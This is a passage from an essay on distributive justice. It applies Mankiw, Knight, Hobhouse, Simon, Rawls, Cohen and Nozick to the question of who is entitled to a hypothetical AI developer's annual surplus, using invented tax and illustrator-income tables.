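### Just deserts and its critics

The Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw gave the best-known modern statement of the view that people deserve what they contribute. In *Defending the One Percent* (2013), he imagines a society in which incomes are perfectly equal until an entrepreneur invents something that everyone wants. Each person buys it for, say, $100. All the buyers are better off, and the entrepreneur is now far richer than everyone else. Mankiw doubts that the government has any reason to undo the result.

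His principle, which he calls "just deserts", is that pay should match contribution. In a perfectly competitive economy, people would earn their marginal product and the state would have no reason to change anyone's income. He allows taxes that make firms pay for harm to others, and progressive taxes to fund public goods, including poverty relief. But he thinks a top rate of 75 percent would be wrong even if it did not discourage anyone from working.

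His examples do not fit his benchmark well. He names Steve Jobs developing the iPod, J. K. Rowling writing the Harry Potter books and Steven Spielberg directing films, and all three sold ideas protected by patents or copyright. Without copyright, other printers would sell Rowling's books for little more than the cost of printing them. She may deserve her fortune, but she would not have earned it under competition, so the case for it must rest on something other than her marginal product.

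Mankiw could appeal instead to the total benefit a model provides. If most customers gain more from the model than they pay for it, the example firm receives less than it gives. This is right about customers, and it explains why they don't feel cheated. But the chipmaker, the power company and the people who wrote the training data could make the same claim, since the model wouldn't exist without them either. If each deserves the whole benefit that would be lost without its contribution, their claims again add up to several times what there is to share.

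In *Poor Arguments for the Rich?*, Baumann finds three gaps in Mankiw's view: the criteria for desert, the way to measure it, and a missing "desert function" to convert contributions into incomes. Even if one researcher contributed a thousand times as much as another, we would need a further argument to show that she deserves a thousand times the pay rather than, for example, ten times.

Other critics dispute the facts. Solow, in *Greg Mankiw and the One Percent*, objects that Mankiw writes as if the rich were mainly innovators whose products greatly benefit everyone else. This objection has little force against an AI developer, which does sell something new. *Just Deserts?*, an essay on American earnings, disputes the theory of marginal productivity and points to bargaining power. Bargaining power may better explain why an AI firm pays a leading researcher so much more than someone who rates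 its model's answers. Mankiw himself would not defend profits that come from political favours or monopoly privileges. He would rather remove the privilege than tax the income, so if the example firm's surplus comes from a barrier to competition, he would advise removing the barrier.

Some prominent defenders of the market did not believe that it pays people what they deserve. In *The Ethics of Competition* (1923), Knight argued that income goes to the owners of productive resources, including talents, and is no better justified than their ownership. He thought this ownership came from inheritance, luck and effort, probably in that order of importance. The value of a contribution also depends on what other people want and how many others can supply it. A translator's contribution may be worth less this year than last, even if she is just as gifted and hard-working, because a model now does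 the same work for a few cents.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that markets pay for a result's value to other people, while merit depends on how someone acted, including how hard they tried and what they could have foreseen. Hayek thought it was good that pay doesn't follow merit, because otherwise some authority would have to judge everyone's efforts. His argument counts against any claim that the example firm's researchers deserve $25 billion for their effort. It counts less against Mankiw, who bases desert on results. Knight's argument is more damaging to Mankiw because it applies to results as well.

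### Knowledge from the past

In George's story the community makes the land valuable. Several later writers made a similar claim about knowledge. If they are right, an AI developer is more like the settler than George's account implies.

The British sociologist L. T. Hobhouse did so in *Economic Liberalism*, a chapter of his 1911 book *Liberalism*, and returned to the subject in *The Elements of Social Justice* (1922). Hobhouse wrote that a businessman who thinks he made his own fortune forgets the settled order that let him trade, the skilled workers he hired, and the inventions that generations of scientists built up. He called society an "indispensable partner" in making the money.

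Hobhouse also proposed dividing it so that each person receives whatever it takes to bring out and sustain their best work, and the community gets the rest. He would find the dividing line by experiment. If the state taxes some kind of income and people carry on as before, the tax has taken only what they didn't need. This line is nearly the one between the example firm's costs and its surplus, so his rule would give the $25 billion to the public. But even if the firm doesn't need the money, it doesn't follow that society produced it, since a singer who would have performed for much less still did the singing.

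Seaman (1978), in *L. T. Hobhouse and the Theory of Social Liberalism*, argues that Hobhouse justified much of his programme with a classical liberal morality he had rejected elsewhere. Hobhouse's description of society as a partner supports this reading, because it treats society as one more producer with a claim to its product. He therefore faces the same measurement problem as Clark.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, guessed at the partner's share. In *UBI and Flat Tax*, he compares rich countries with poor ones and concludes that social capital, by which he mainly means stored knowledge, produces about 90 percent of income in the rich ones. He says one could defend a flat income tax of 90 percent on moral grounds, to return this wealth to its real owners. He suggests 70 percent for the United States, with about half of the revenue paying for all government programmes and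 the rest giving every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would then keep 30 percent of their income, which is three times the share he thinks they earned.

If Simon's 90 percent applied to the surplus, the example firm would owe $22.5 billion and keep $2.5 billion. Under Paine's nine-tenths for improvement, those amounts were reversed.

*The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from Alperovitz and Daly's 2008 book *Unjust Deserts*, reaches a similar figure from studies of economic growth. Output per person in the United States has grown more than twentyfold since 1800, though people are no cleverer and work no harder. In 1957 Robert Solow calculated that nearly 90 percent of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 came from technical change in the broadest sense, rather than additional labour or capital. William Baumol attributed nearly 90 percent of current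 output to innovation since 1870.

These figures show that knowledge matters enormously, but they don't quite support Alperovitz and Daly's conclusion, because they don't separate the knowledge people inherited from the knowledge they added. Solow measured growth, and the technical change he found includes whatever people invented during those forty years. The 90 percent therefore includes the work of an engineer who designed a better engine in 1930. Baumol's figure, if brought up to date, would likewise include the work of the example firm's researchers.

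In Lardner's interview *Unjust Deserts*, Daly asks how far Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, would have got without the knowledge he inherited for free. Daly thinks he would have got not much further than a stone-age toolmaker, and that he deserves only that much. The example firm would fare no better, since it would have no model at all without writing, mathematics or computers. But this test removes the whole inheritance at once, as Locke's arithmetic removed all the land, and the inheritance would also produce nothing without living people to use it.

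### Whether everyone had the same inheritance

Defenders of the developer can reply that everyone had access to the same books, papers and public code, so the inheritance can't explain why one firm built a valuable model and others didn't. Hobhouse partly concedes this when he says that one person makes much better use than another of the opportunities society offers, and that this better use is the basis of a personal claim to reward. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, goes further and accuses Alperovitz and Daly of massively undervaluing individual intellectual work.

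The reply explains why there is a gap between firms but not why it is so large. Suppose two developers have the same staff and chips, but one uses them 20 percent better. With little inherited knowledge, they might produce 12 and 10 units. With ten times as much knowledge, they would produce 120 and 100. The better firm leads because of its skill, but its lead is 20 rather than 2 because of knowledge that neither firm created. The arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the 20 to credit to the firm's skill and how much to the inherited knowledge.

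Access was also less equal than the reply assumes. Simon notes that societies commonly give some members preferred access to social capital. Anyone can read a published paper on training language models, but a talented programmer in a poor country can't try out the same ideas at the scale of the example firm, which spends $45 billion a year on chips and power.

More equal access would not clearly help the firm, because it would also make the firm easier to replace. Alperovitz tells Lardner that Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and a rival inventor, Elisha Gray, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If a rival would have released much the same model six months later, the example firm gave the world six extra months of use. That might still be worth a great deal, but the firm's surplus could last for years. A firm that stayed far ahead of equally well-supplied rivals for a decade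 would have much better evidence of an unusual contribution.

Suppose that Alperovitz and Daly are right anyway, and the developer deserves only a small part of the surplus. They infer that people should share the benefits of inherited knowledge equally, or at least more equally, because nobody alive deserves them more than anyone else. But most of the people who built up that knowledge are dead, and it isn't obvious why a present-day government should collect on their behalf. Alperovitz and Daly call the knowledge a gift, and Sternberg accuses them of confusion about gifts. People who accept a gift don't normally have to pay for it. If nobody deserves a banknote lying in the street, it doesn't follow that every passer-by deserves an equal share of it, and the same is true of the undeserved part of the surplus. The case for sharing that part would then have to come from need or some other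 principle of fairness.

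## 1971: Rawls's difference principle

Even if nobody deserves the surplus, a society needs rules for dividing it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the American philosopher John Rawls addressed this problem for all income and wealth. He asked which rules people would accept if they didn't know how the rules would affect them personally. He concluded that inequalities are just only if they do as much as possible for the people who have least.

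### The original position and the two principles

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or what they will want from life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry explains that they know general facts about economics, psychology and other sciences, and that they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice.

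Rawls calls this imaginary situation the original position. It excludes arguments that people would make only because they knew what would benefit them. The founder of an AI company might want inventors to keep everything, and an illustrator who has lost work to a model might want them to keep nothing. Behind the veil, neither would know which of the two they were.

Rawls thinks people in this position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the vote, free speech, freedom of conscience and the right to hold personal property. The second has two parts. One requires positions to be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that equally talented and motivated people have about the same prospects whatever class they were born into. The other, the difference principle, requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit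 of the least advantaged.

Rawls ranks the difference principle below his first principle, which protects equal basic liberties, and below fair equality of opportunity. A society therefore may not give up free speech for higher incomes, or fair opportunity for larger transfers. His list of basic liberties doesn't include a right to own means of production or unlimited freedom of contract. Model weights are means of production, so a developer can't appeal to the first principle to block a tax or a new ownership rule. The first principle may even count against the surplus, because Rawls would object if $25 billion a year let a few shareholders dominate elections, however much the poor gained.

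Suppose people behind the veil must choose between two economies. In the first, the poorest have $30,000 a year and the average is $60,000. In the second, the poorest have $25,000 and the average is $90,000. The difference principle favours the first. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the higher average.

Rawls objects to the compromise of maximising the average above a guaranteed minimum. He argues that its defenders can't explain how high the minimum should be, and may be relying on something like the difference principle when they set it. But he conceded in a 1990 preface that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for equal liberty and fair opportunity, which is significant for anyone who wants to use the principle to divide an AI firm's surplus.

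### Rules and single transactions

Rawls applies the difference principle to the basic structure, meaning the major institutions, such as property law, markets and taxation, that shape people's prospects from birth. He doesn't apply it to a single sale or to one company's profits. He holds that if the institutions are just, the incomes they produce are just too. He compares this to gambling, where the money each person has after a series of fair bets is fairly theirs and the result needs no further test.

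According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, the proper comparison is between whole economic systems that respect the basic liberties and fair opportunity. It would therefore be a mistake to ask whether the example firm's $25 billion, taken alone, benefits the worst-off. The surplus could be just even if the firm gave none of it away, provided taxes already did enough for the worst-off, and a firm's generosity wouldn't make an unjust tax system just.

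### Talent, effort and legitimate expectations

In section 12, Rawls begins his case against desert with a free market in which jobs are open to anyone able to do them. People's incomes still depend partly on their parents' wealth, which they didn't earn. Good schools could reduce that influence, but incomes would then depend on talent, which nobody earned either. He thinks anyone who objects to the influence of family wealth should also object to the influence of talent. Although people choose to make an effort, he argues in sections 12 and 17 that even the willingness to try depends on a fortunate upbringing. He adds in section 48 that gifted people are more likely to strive, and that there is no way to subtract their good luck.

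In his other argument, Rawls uses Knight's point that the value of a contribution depends on supply and demand against Clark's theory of pay. With better access to education, more people could train as AI researchers, and each would then receive less under Clark's rule. The reference entry *Legitimate expectations* (2015) calls this rejection of prior moral desert one of the most radical features of Rawls's theory.

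The argument from luck may rule out too many claims of desert. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the things that make people deserving needn't themselves be deserved. A runner did nothing to earn her lungs, but she can still deserve to win. The argument about prices is harder to answer. Mankiw wants to judge tax rules by what people contribute, but the size of a contribution depends partly on the rules already in force. The example firm's surplus would be much smaller if the law let departing employees publish its weights, so we can't use the size of that surplus to decide whether the law should protect them.

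Rawls replaces desert with legitimate expectations. People who do what just rules reward have a right to the reward. Suppose just rules tax the surplus at 20 percent. The example firm's owners can legitimately expect to keep $20 billion of this year's $25 billion surplus, and a government that took the money afterwards would break its word. But they have no prior claim to a 20 percent rate next year, because their claim to the $20 billion comes from the rules and so can't settle what the rules should be.

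Rawls says much the same about tariffs. If free trade is better for the least advantaged, a government may remove a tariff even when an industry needs it to prosper, though it may also ease the losses this causes. Someone who bought AI shares expecting low taxes is in roughly the same position as a manufacturer protected by a tariff.

Even this limited claim depends on the rules being just. Rawls warns that real economies with private ownership may be gravely unjust, and a developer in such an economy would have a weaker claim to what it was due under the law.

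### The example firm's tax rate

Rawls would raise the guaranteed minimum until a further increase would make the least advantaged worse off, because the taxes to fund it would do too much damage to the economy. The same method works for a tax on surplus. The invented figures below are in billions of dollars a year, with all the revenue going to the worst-off.

| Tax rate | Surplus | Transfer to the worst-off | Their gain from better products | Their total gain |
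|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 40% | 22 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| 70% | 14 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 12.6 |
| 90% | 4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

If only the transfers count, 70 percent is the best of these rates. At 90 percent, the owners keep $0.4 billion instead of $4.2 billion, and the worst-off also get less. At 40 percent, the owners keep $13.2 billion, and the worst-off get $1 billion less than they could. Rawls considers taxing too little the worse mistake. He calls a society that taxes too much "just throughout", though not perfectly just, because everything the better-off have still helps those below them. In a society that taxes too little, some of what the better-off have comes at the expense of the worst-off.

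The last two columns assume that the worst-off also benefit from better products, such as cheap tutoring or medical advice, by an amount equal to a fifth of the surplus. The best rate is then 40 percent. It changes from 70 to 40 percent once this benefit exceeds an eighth of the surplus. A zero rate would be the best of the four only if the products were worth nearly three times the surplus to the worst-off.

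Two people can fully accept the difference principle and still disagree about the tax if they disagree about how quickly the surplus shrinks or how much the products help the poor. None of this shows what a real tax rate should be.

If the surplus were pure economic rent and the government could identify it perfectly, taxing it wouldn't shrink it at all. A 90 percent tax would then raise $22.5 billion, and the difference principle would favour a rate close to 100 percent. In practice, a firm may report its profits in another country, or officials may mistake the reward for taking a risk for rent and discourage the next investment. Fixing these problems would raise the tax rate that is best for the worst-off.

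The table also covers only one year's money, whereas Rawls judges institutions by the long-term prospects of the least advantaged, and counts authority and the social conditions for self-respect as well as income. A tax that delayed useful medicines by ten years would do harm that the table leaves out, as would a low tax that left many people dependent on a company they had no say in.

### Cohen's objection to incentives

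The table is based on the assumption that some people will produce less if the tax rises. G. A. Cohen asked in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) why people who believed in the difference principle would do this.

Cohen's example is the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Its defenders could argue that inequality is justified when it helps the worst-off, that talented people produce more at the lower rate, and that the worst-off gain as a result. Cohen doesn't dispute the facts, but he imagines the rich making this argument to the poor face to face. The poor could ask why the rich would work less at 60 percent, when they would still be much better off than the poor.

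Cohen compares the rich to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper can't treat the second premise as an unfortunate fact, because he makes it true.

In the example, if everyone worked and invested as much at a 70 percent tax as at zero, the transfer would be $17.5 billion instead of $9.8 billion. Cohen would ask talented people to justify whatever part of the $7.7 billion difference comes from their unwillingness to work at that tax rate. He sets aside returns on capital, so his argument applies more directly to a star researcher who would quit over a tax than to a pension fund that would buy other shares.

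The rich might say that the poor would do the same in their place. Cohen answers that a slaveholder could say this to a slave, and it would justify nothing. A better reply is that people may favour their own interests to a reasonable extent, even if this does some harm to those worse off. Cohen accepts this but doubts that it could justify the extremes of wealth and poverty in Britain. He admits that this answer doesn't defeat Rawls, whose ideal society would have much less inequality. *The Permissibility of Prerogative Grounded Incentives in Liberal Egalitarianism* (2005) examines whether this personal prerogative could justify incentive payments and finds fault with the argument that it could.

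Cohen does not object to extra pay for especially unpleasant work. A researcher who gives up her evenings for three years could ask for more pay on that ground, but probably not for a large share of $25 billion.

Rawls's defenders usually reply that the difference principle governs institutions and leaves people free to choose their jobs for their own reasons. Rawls assumes that people will act justly but are "not prepared to abandon their interests". But he also connects his principle with fraternity, which he describes as not wanting greater advantages unless they benefit people who are less well off. Researchers who felt that way wouldn't bargain so hard. Cohen later added that Rawls singles out institutions because they profoundly affect people's lives, and that everyday choices can affect them just as profoundly.

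*Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (2009), a discussion of Cohen's last major book, describes how he eventually went further and rejected the difference principle itself as a basic principle of justice. A legislature that can't change people's attitudes might still sensibly choose 70 percent, but on Cohen's view it shouldn't call the result fully just.

### Talents as a common asset

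Rawls describes the difference principle as an agreement to treat "the distribution of natural talents as in some respects a common asset". Nozick objected that this makes gifted people a resource for everyone else. Rawls had accused utilitarians of ignoring the separateness of persons, and Nozick thought Rawls had done the same. The objection would fail if people were quite distinct from their talents, but Nozick doubted that much of a person would be left without them.

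The passage concerns the distribution of talents, though, not the talents themselves. Rawls says people have a right to their natural assets, which the first principle protects along with the integrity of the person. Nobody may force a gifted programmer to build models. But others may share the extra income she can earn because people with different abilities work together under common rules, income she could not earn alone on Paine's desert island.

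This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls wants society to own people. It doesn't show that society may take what people earn, which is the question behind Nozick's own theory of entitlement. The complaint about talents also does little to support shareholders' claims, since shareholders can own part of the surplus without having any particular talent.

### Spreading ownership beforehand

Rawls wrote in his 1990 preface that he should have distinguished more sharply between a welfare state and a property-owning democracy, a term he borrowed from the economist James Meade. A welfare state redistributes income at the end of each period to people who have too little, which can leave a small group owning most productive assets and using them to influence politics. In a property-owning democracy, capital and education are widely shared from the start, and inheritance taxes gradually break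 up large fortunes. Paine's proposed grant to every 21-year-old was a simple version of the idea.

Rawls thought that a liberal socialist economy, with publicly owned firms competing in markets, could also be just. He recognised no natural right to private ownership of the means production, or of workers to own their firms. He also wanted the government to keep markets competitive, which might remove some of the example firm's surplus before taxation.

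Suppose that when the example firm was founded, a country had given its 250 million adults equal shares in it, and the surplus stayed at $25 billion. Each adult would receive $100 a year. The poorest tenth would receive $2.5 billion in total, far less than the $9.8 billion that the 70 percent tax would raise for the worst-off. Spreading ownership might therefore do less for their incomes, but it would do more to stop a few owners from gaining political power. Rawls's property-owning democracy also includes transfers.

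If a country starts late, share prices already include the expected surplus. A government that buys shares at the market price then pays for that surplus in advance, and one that takes them without payment upsets their owners' expectations. The public equity funds proposed in 2026 face this problem.

### Who the worst-off are when the product is global

Rawls defines the least advantaged within a single society. He suggests counting everyone with no more income and wealth than an unskilled worker, or everyone with less than half the median, and admits that any such line is partly arbitrary. For an American AI developer, these people would all live in the United States, although its customers and the people who wrote its training data may live almost anywhere.

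Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment already join countries in a shared scheme of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply worldwide. Thomas Pogge argued in *Realizing Rawls* (1989) that a person's nationality is as much a matter of luck as their class or talents. If so, people behind the veil of ignorance shouldn't know their nationality either.

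Rawls disagreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), in which representatives of whole peoples agree on the rules between them. Richer peoples must help poor societies that can't yet support decent institutions, but the duty ends once they can, even if a large gap in wealth remains. He imagines two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the industrialised country is twice as rich, and he thinks it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry contrasts him with utilitarians, who apply one principle to everything from individual actions to international relations.

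That example works only if the poorer country chose to be poorer. A country that has no leading AI developer because it can't afford the chips made no such choice. A better argument for Rawls's position is that no world government sets taxes and property rules for everyone, so there may be no global basic structure for the difference principle to regulate. Beitz and Pogge could answer that trade agreements and patent treaties already set some of these rules, and they affect an AI company more than most companies.

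The disagreement has large practical consequences, since $9.8 billion would provide $245 each for 40 million poor people in the firm's own country, or $14 each for 700 million of the world's poorest.

Looking at one country alone can also mislead. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the same economy with AI owned at home and with AI owned abroad. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.60 with domestic owners and 0.54 with foreign ones. The country looks more equal with foreign owners because the rent leaves it as a licence fee, but its poor are no better off. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that inequality within a country is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to an autonomous AI. A global difference principle would still count the foreign owners' gains, and would require the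 rules that allowed them to be the best for the world's worst-off.

### Rawls in the study of AI

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, applies Rawls's principles to the design and use of AI systems. Gabriel argues that the basic structure consists of people and technology working together. Courts use software to assess who should get bail, banks to decide who gets a loan, and governments to decide who receives benefits. These systems profoundly affect people's prospects and influence how individual choices add up to inequality over time. Gabriel concludes that Rawls's principles for the basic structure apply to them.

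Gabriel reads the difference principle as requiring an AI system in such a role to make the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would, not just better off than they are now. He therefore rejects the idea that companies may build whatever they like as long as governments redistribute the money later. A benefits system that humiliates applicants damages their self-respect, and a larger payment doesn't repair that. Even if the example firm's $25 billion were justly taxed, its products could still be unjust.

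Applying the difference principle to one system at a time fits poorly with Rawls's focus on whole institutions. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) criticises an attempt to use it in designing a consumer messaging app for skipping the principles that take priority over it and ignoring Rawls's measure of advantage. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that principles for the basic structure weren't meant to guide individual actions. These criticisms are convincing for a messaging app, but less so for software that decides who gets public housing.

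Researchers still use the principle in both ways. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) formally defines it in work on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) puts more weight on the order of Rawls's principles, and holds that efficiency can't justify AI practices that undermine basic rights.

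*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more hostile to Rawls, treating him as typical of a tradition that keeps political liberties equal while justifying economic inequality. It doubts that democracies built on this separation can control AI companies. Many real democracies may deserve the criticism, but it is less fair to Rawls, who wanted to disperse wealth partly because he thought large concentrations of it would make government representative in appearance only.

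## From 1974: Nozick's entitlement theory and the dispute over unowned resources

Rawls looked for fair rules for dividing a society's income. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) denied that there is a common pile of income to divide. People make things, trade them and give them away, and each person's holdings result from many separate decisions. Nozick thought that whether a holding is just depends on how its owner got it.

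### Three principles and a basketball player

Nozick's theory has three principles. The principle of justice in acquisition covers how someone may come to own something unowned. The principle of justice in transfer covers how ownership may pass from one person to another, for example by sale or gift, but not by theft or fraud. The principle of rectification covers what should happen when someone has broken either of these rules. People are entitled to whatever they got by just acquisition, or by just transfer from someone entitled to it.

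Nozick's best-known argument is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose a society starts with whatever distribution of money Nozick's critics consider fair. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket, and a million people come to watch him that season. He earns $250,000 and has far more than anyone else. The fans had a right to their money and chose to spend it on him, and the people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick thinks no one has grounds for complaint. A government that wanted to keep the original distribution would have to stop people from paying Chamberlain or keep taking the money from him.

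This gives the example firm its best case so far. Customers chose to pay it $100 billion for its answers, investors chose to risk their savings, and the staff and suppliers agreed to their pay. The firm would have operated without the last $25 billion, but that doesn't weaken its claim under this theory, because Nozick doesn't ask whether Chamberlain would have played for less. The claim doesn't depend on hard work either. An heir can be as entitled to a fortune as the person who built it, which is why this is a theory of entitlement and not of desert. Because entitlements can be transferred, the theory covers someone who bought shares last week as well as the researchers who trained the model.

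Nozick's theory helps developers claim the surplus, but it doesn't make that claim depend on labour. Work matters in the theory only as one way of coming to own something, so a firm that won its model in a fair lottery would have the same right to the surplus as one that built its model.

The Chamberlain argument also depends on what the fans owned at the start. If their fair shares came with a standing rule that the state taxes very large incomes, any quarter they gave Chamberlain would be subject to that tax, and the state would take nothing that was fully theirs to give. Nozick assumes that people may pass on the whole of a fair share. Mack (2022), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, reports another gap, which the philosopher Hillel Steiner found. The argument counts against rules that a government must keep applying, but not against giving each person a share of nature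 once, at the beginning.

### What the firm took from the common

G. A. Cohen pressed this question in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985). He points out that markets only transfer titles that somebody already has. Nobody makes anything out of nothing, so every piece of private property can be traced back to something that nobody owned. If the first title to that thing was bad, willing customers later on can't make up for it.

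Nozick doubted Locke's idea of mixing labour with things, using the example of tomato juice poured into the sea, but he kept a version of the Lockean proviso. He noted that someone who fences a field may deprive others of the chance to acquire a field of their own, and of the use of land where their animals used to graze. A rule against causing the first harm would threaten all property in land. Under that rule, Y would wrong Z by taking the last free field. X, who took the field before that, would then have wronged Y by leaving no field that Y could permissibly take, and so on back to the first person who fenced one.

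Nozick therefore settled on a weaker proviso, under which an acquisition fails only if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use the thing freely and the owner doesn't compensate them. Nobody may charge whatever they like for the only water in a desert, whether they took the only water hole, bought all the water from separate owners, or own the only water hole that hasn't dried up. But Nozick believed that a free market would not in fact breach the proviso, because the baseline is life without private property and people in market societies are so much richer than that.

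He then considers a medical researcher who makes a drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Even if people will die without the drug, the researcher hasn't breached the proviso, because the chemicals are still easy to get and without him there would be no drug. Nozick compares him to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation. She eats ordinary food to keep up her strength, but this doesn't give anyone a right to her services.

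The example firm is in much the same position with public text, since it copied web pages and left the originals in place. Chips are a harder case, because a firm that bought enough of them might leave rivals unable to train anything. But chips wouldn't exist without a great deal of private investment, so the rivals would probably still be above Nozick's very low baseline for comparison. His theory therefore gives little support to the view that a shortage of chips makes the surplus unfair.

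Nozick is less generous to inventors who use the law to exclude others. He imagines someone who finds a rare substance in a remote place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, since nobody else would have found it. Over time it becomes more likely that someone would have, so the finder's right may weaken. A patent likewise deprives people who would have made the invention themselves. Nozick would let independent inventors use and sell their own versions, though they might have to prove that they worked independently. Since people who have heard of an invention seldom reinvent it, he also suggests that a patent should last about as long as independent invention would have taken.

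Suppose the example firm patented the method behind its model, and the patent brought in the full $25 billion surplus every year for ten years. If rivals would have found the method in two years, Nozick's limit would protect only $50 billion of the $250 billion. The limit mostly doesn't apply to a firm that keeps its weights secret and patents nothing, because rivals are free to train their own models.

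Lehto (2026), in *A Point So Fundamental*, finds the time limit on patents hard to reconcile with the rest of Nozick's theory. The limit restricts an actual inventor for the sake of people who haven't invented anything, and when the patent expires, even people who had no chance of making the invention can use it. Lehto also asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to land, since latecomers would have found the field sooner or later. If anything, the argument is stronger for land, because the field would have existed without its first owner. Nozick's short remark about patents may therefore justify limits on many other kinds of property.

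Libertarians also disagree about whether anyone can own an idea. As Lehto recounts, the novelist Ayn Rand defended patents and copyright as a right to the product of one's mind, while the patent lawyer Stephan Kinsella holds that property rights apply only to scarce things. Lehto's article takes its title from a passage in which Nozick described the dispute without taking a side.

Rand's view would support an AI developer's claim to own its weights, but it would also mean that many of the pages in the training data already had owners, whose consent the firm may have needed. Kinsella's view would let the firm copy those pages freely, but would give it no property right against strangers who got hold of a leaked copy of its weights and ran it on their own chips. The firm could then rely only on secrecy, its rights over its own computers, and its contracts with staff and customers.

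### People who lose work to the model

Nozick admits that he hasn't worked out the right baseline for the proviso, which is the situation to compare people's present position with. The baseline matters a great deal to people whose work helped to train a model that now competes with them. The invented figures below, in dollars a year, are for two illustrators whose drawings the firm used to train its model. One of them has kept most of her customers.

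| | First illustrator | Second illustrator |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings if there were no model | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Earnings now | 52,000 | 35,000 |
| Benefit from cheaper services | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Total now | 64,000 | 45,000 |
| Change | +4,000 | −15,000 |

The first illustrator is better off than in a world without the model and the second is much worse off, but both are far better off than in a world without private property. If the firm had left out only the second illustrator's drawings, she would have lost almost as much, because one person's pictures make hardly any difference to a model trained on an enormous number of them. But if every illustrator had refused, the firm might have had no model that could draw. The copying therefore looks very harmful when one considers all the artists together, even though it looks harmless when one considers each separately.

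Nozick can avoid choosing among these baselines here. His proviso covers only people who are worse off because they can no longer use the thing someone acquired, and the second illustrator can still use her drawings. He explicitly excludes a seller's loss from competition when someone else acquires materials and makes the same kind of product. On his view, neither illustrator has a complaint under the proviso.

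This answer assumes that the firm was free to use the materials. Under Nozick's theory, a carpenter has no complaint against a rival for winning his customers, but he does if the rival used timber from his shed. That complaint is about theft, and it would be just as valid if he had lost no customers. The second illustrator therefore has to show that the firm wronged her by copying the drawings. If it didn't, Nozick would not make it compensate her for lost income.

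Someone who thinks this is too harsh could ask the firm to make up the difference. If a million people had each lost $15,000 a year, full compensation would cost $15 billion, and the firm would keep $10 billion of its surplus.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a broader proviso in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Torek explains it, I may not better my situation by interacting with you in a way that leaves you worse off than you could have expected to be in my absence. Without the firm, the second illustrator would have $60,000, so she seems to have a complaint and the first does not. The firm could answer that she would have lost her customers anyway, because a rival would have released much the same model. That may be true, but the firm could then hardly also claim, like the medical researcher, that people would have nothing without it.

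### If some of the inputs were stolen

Suppose that some of the books in the training data were pirated copies, as authors later alleged in lawsuits against real developers, and that using them wronged the authors. Nozick's principle of rectification then applies. It requires estimating what would have happened without the injustice and moving present holdings closer to that outcome. Nozick knew of no thorough account of how to do this.

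The owner of a stolen bicycle gets it back, perhaps with something for the inconvenience, but the remedy for the books depends on what the firm would have done instead. It might have bought one copy of each for $50 million in total. The authors might have held out for 4 percent of the surplus, which is $1 billion a year. Or they might have refused, and the firm might have trained a worse model with a surplus of $18 billion. In that last case, the firm is $7 billion a year richer than it should be, but the authors aren't $7 billion poorer, because they would have received nothing from a model that didn't use their books. Nozick's principle doesn't make clear who should get the money.

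It is also unclear how much one stolen input weakens a claim to the finished product. A contributor to the Bleeding Heart Libertarians symposium on land argues that owning a product depends on owning the labour and natural resources that went into it, which explains why slave-owners don't rightfully own what their slaves produced. Taken strictly, this would deny a developer clear title to its model's weights because of a single pirated novel, which seems excessive. Someone who bakes a wedding cake with one stolen egg owes the egg's owner compensation, perhaps with a penalty, but not the cake. A developer that stole half its training data would be harder to excuse, and Nozick gives no rule for the cases in between.

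This gets harder as time passes, because many of those who own the firm when a court rules may have bought their shares long after the copying. Mack recalls Nozick saying in the 1970s that he would like an account of the "half-lives" of historical injustices, but Nozick never produced one.

In chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick considers a rough rule to use when a society has little reliable history. He reasons that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and that the poorest people are the most likely to be victims or their descendants. A society might therefore arrange its institutions to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. This is close to Rawls's difference principle, and Nozick doubts that it is the right rule of thumb. But, as Lehto points out, he also says that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of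 transfer payments without first examining the history. A developer that wants to cite Nozick against a tax on its surplus would have to show that its own history, and that of the property it bought, is sufficiently free of injustice.

### Equal claims to what nobody made

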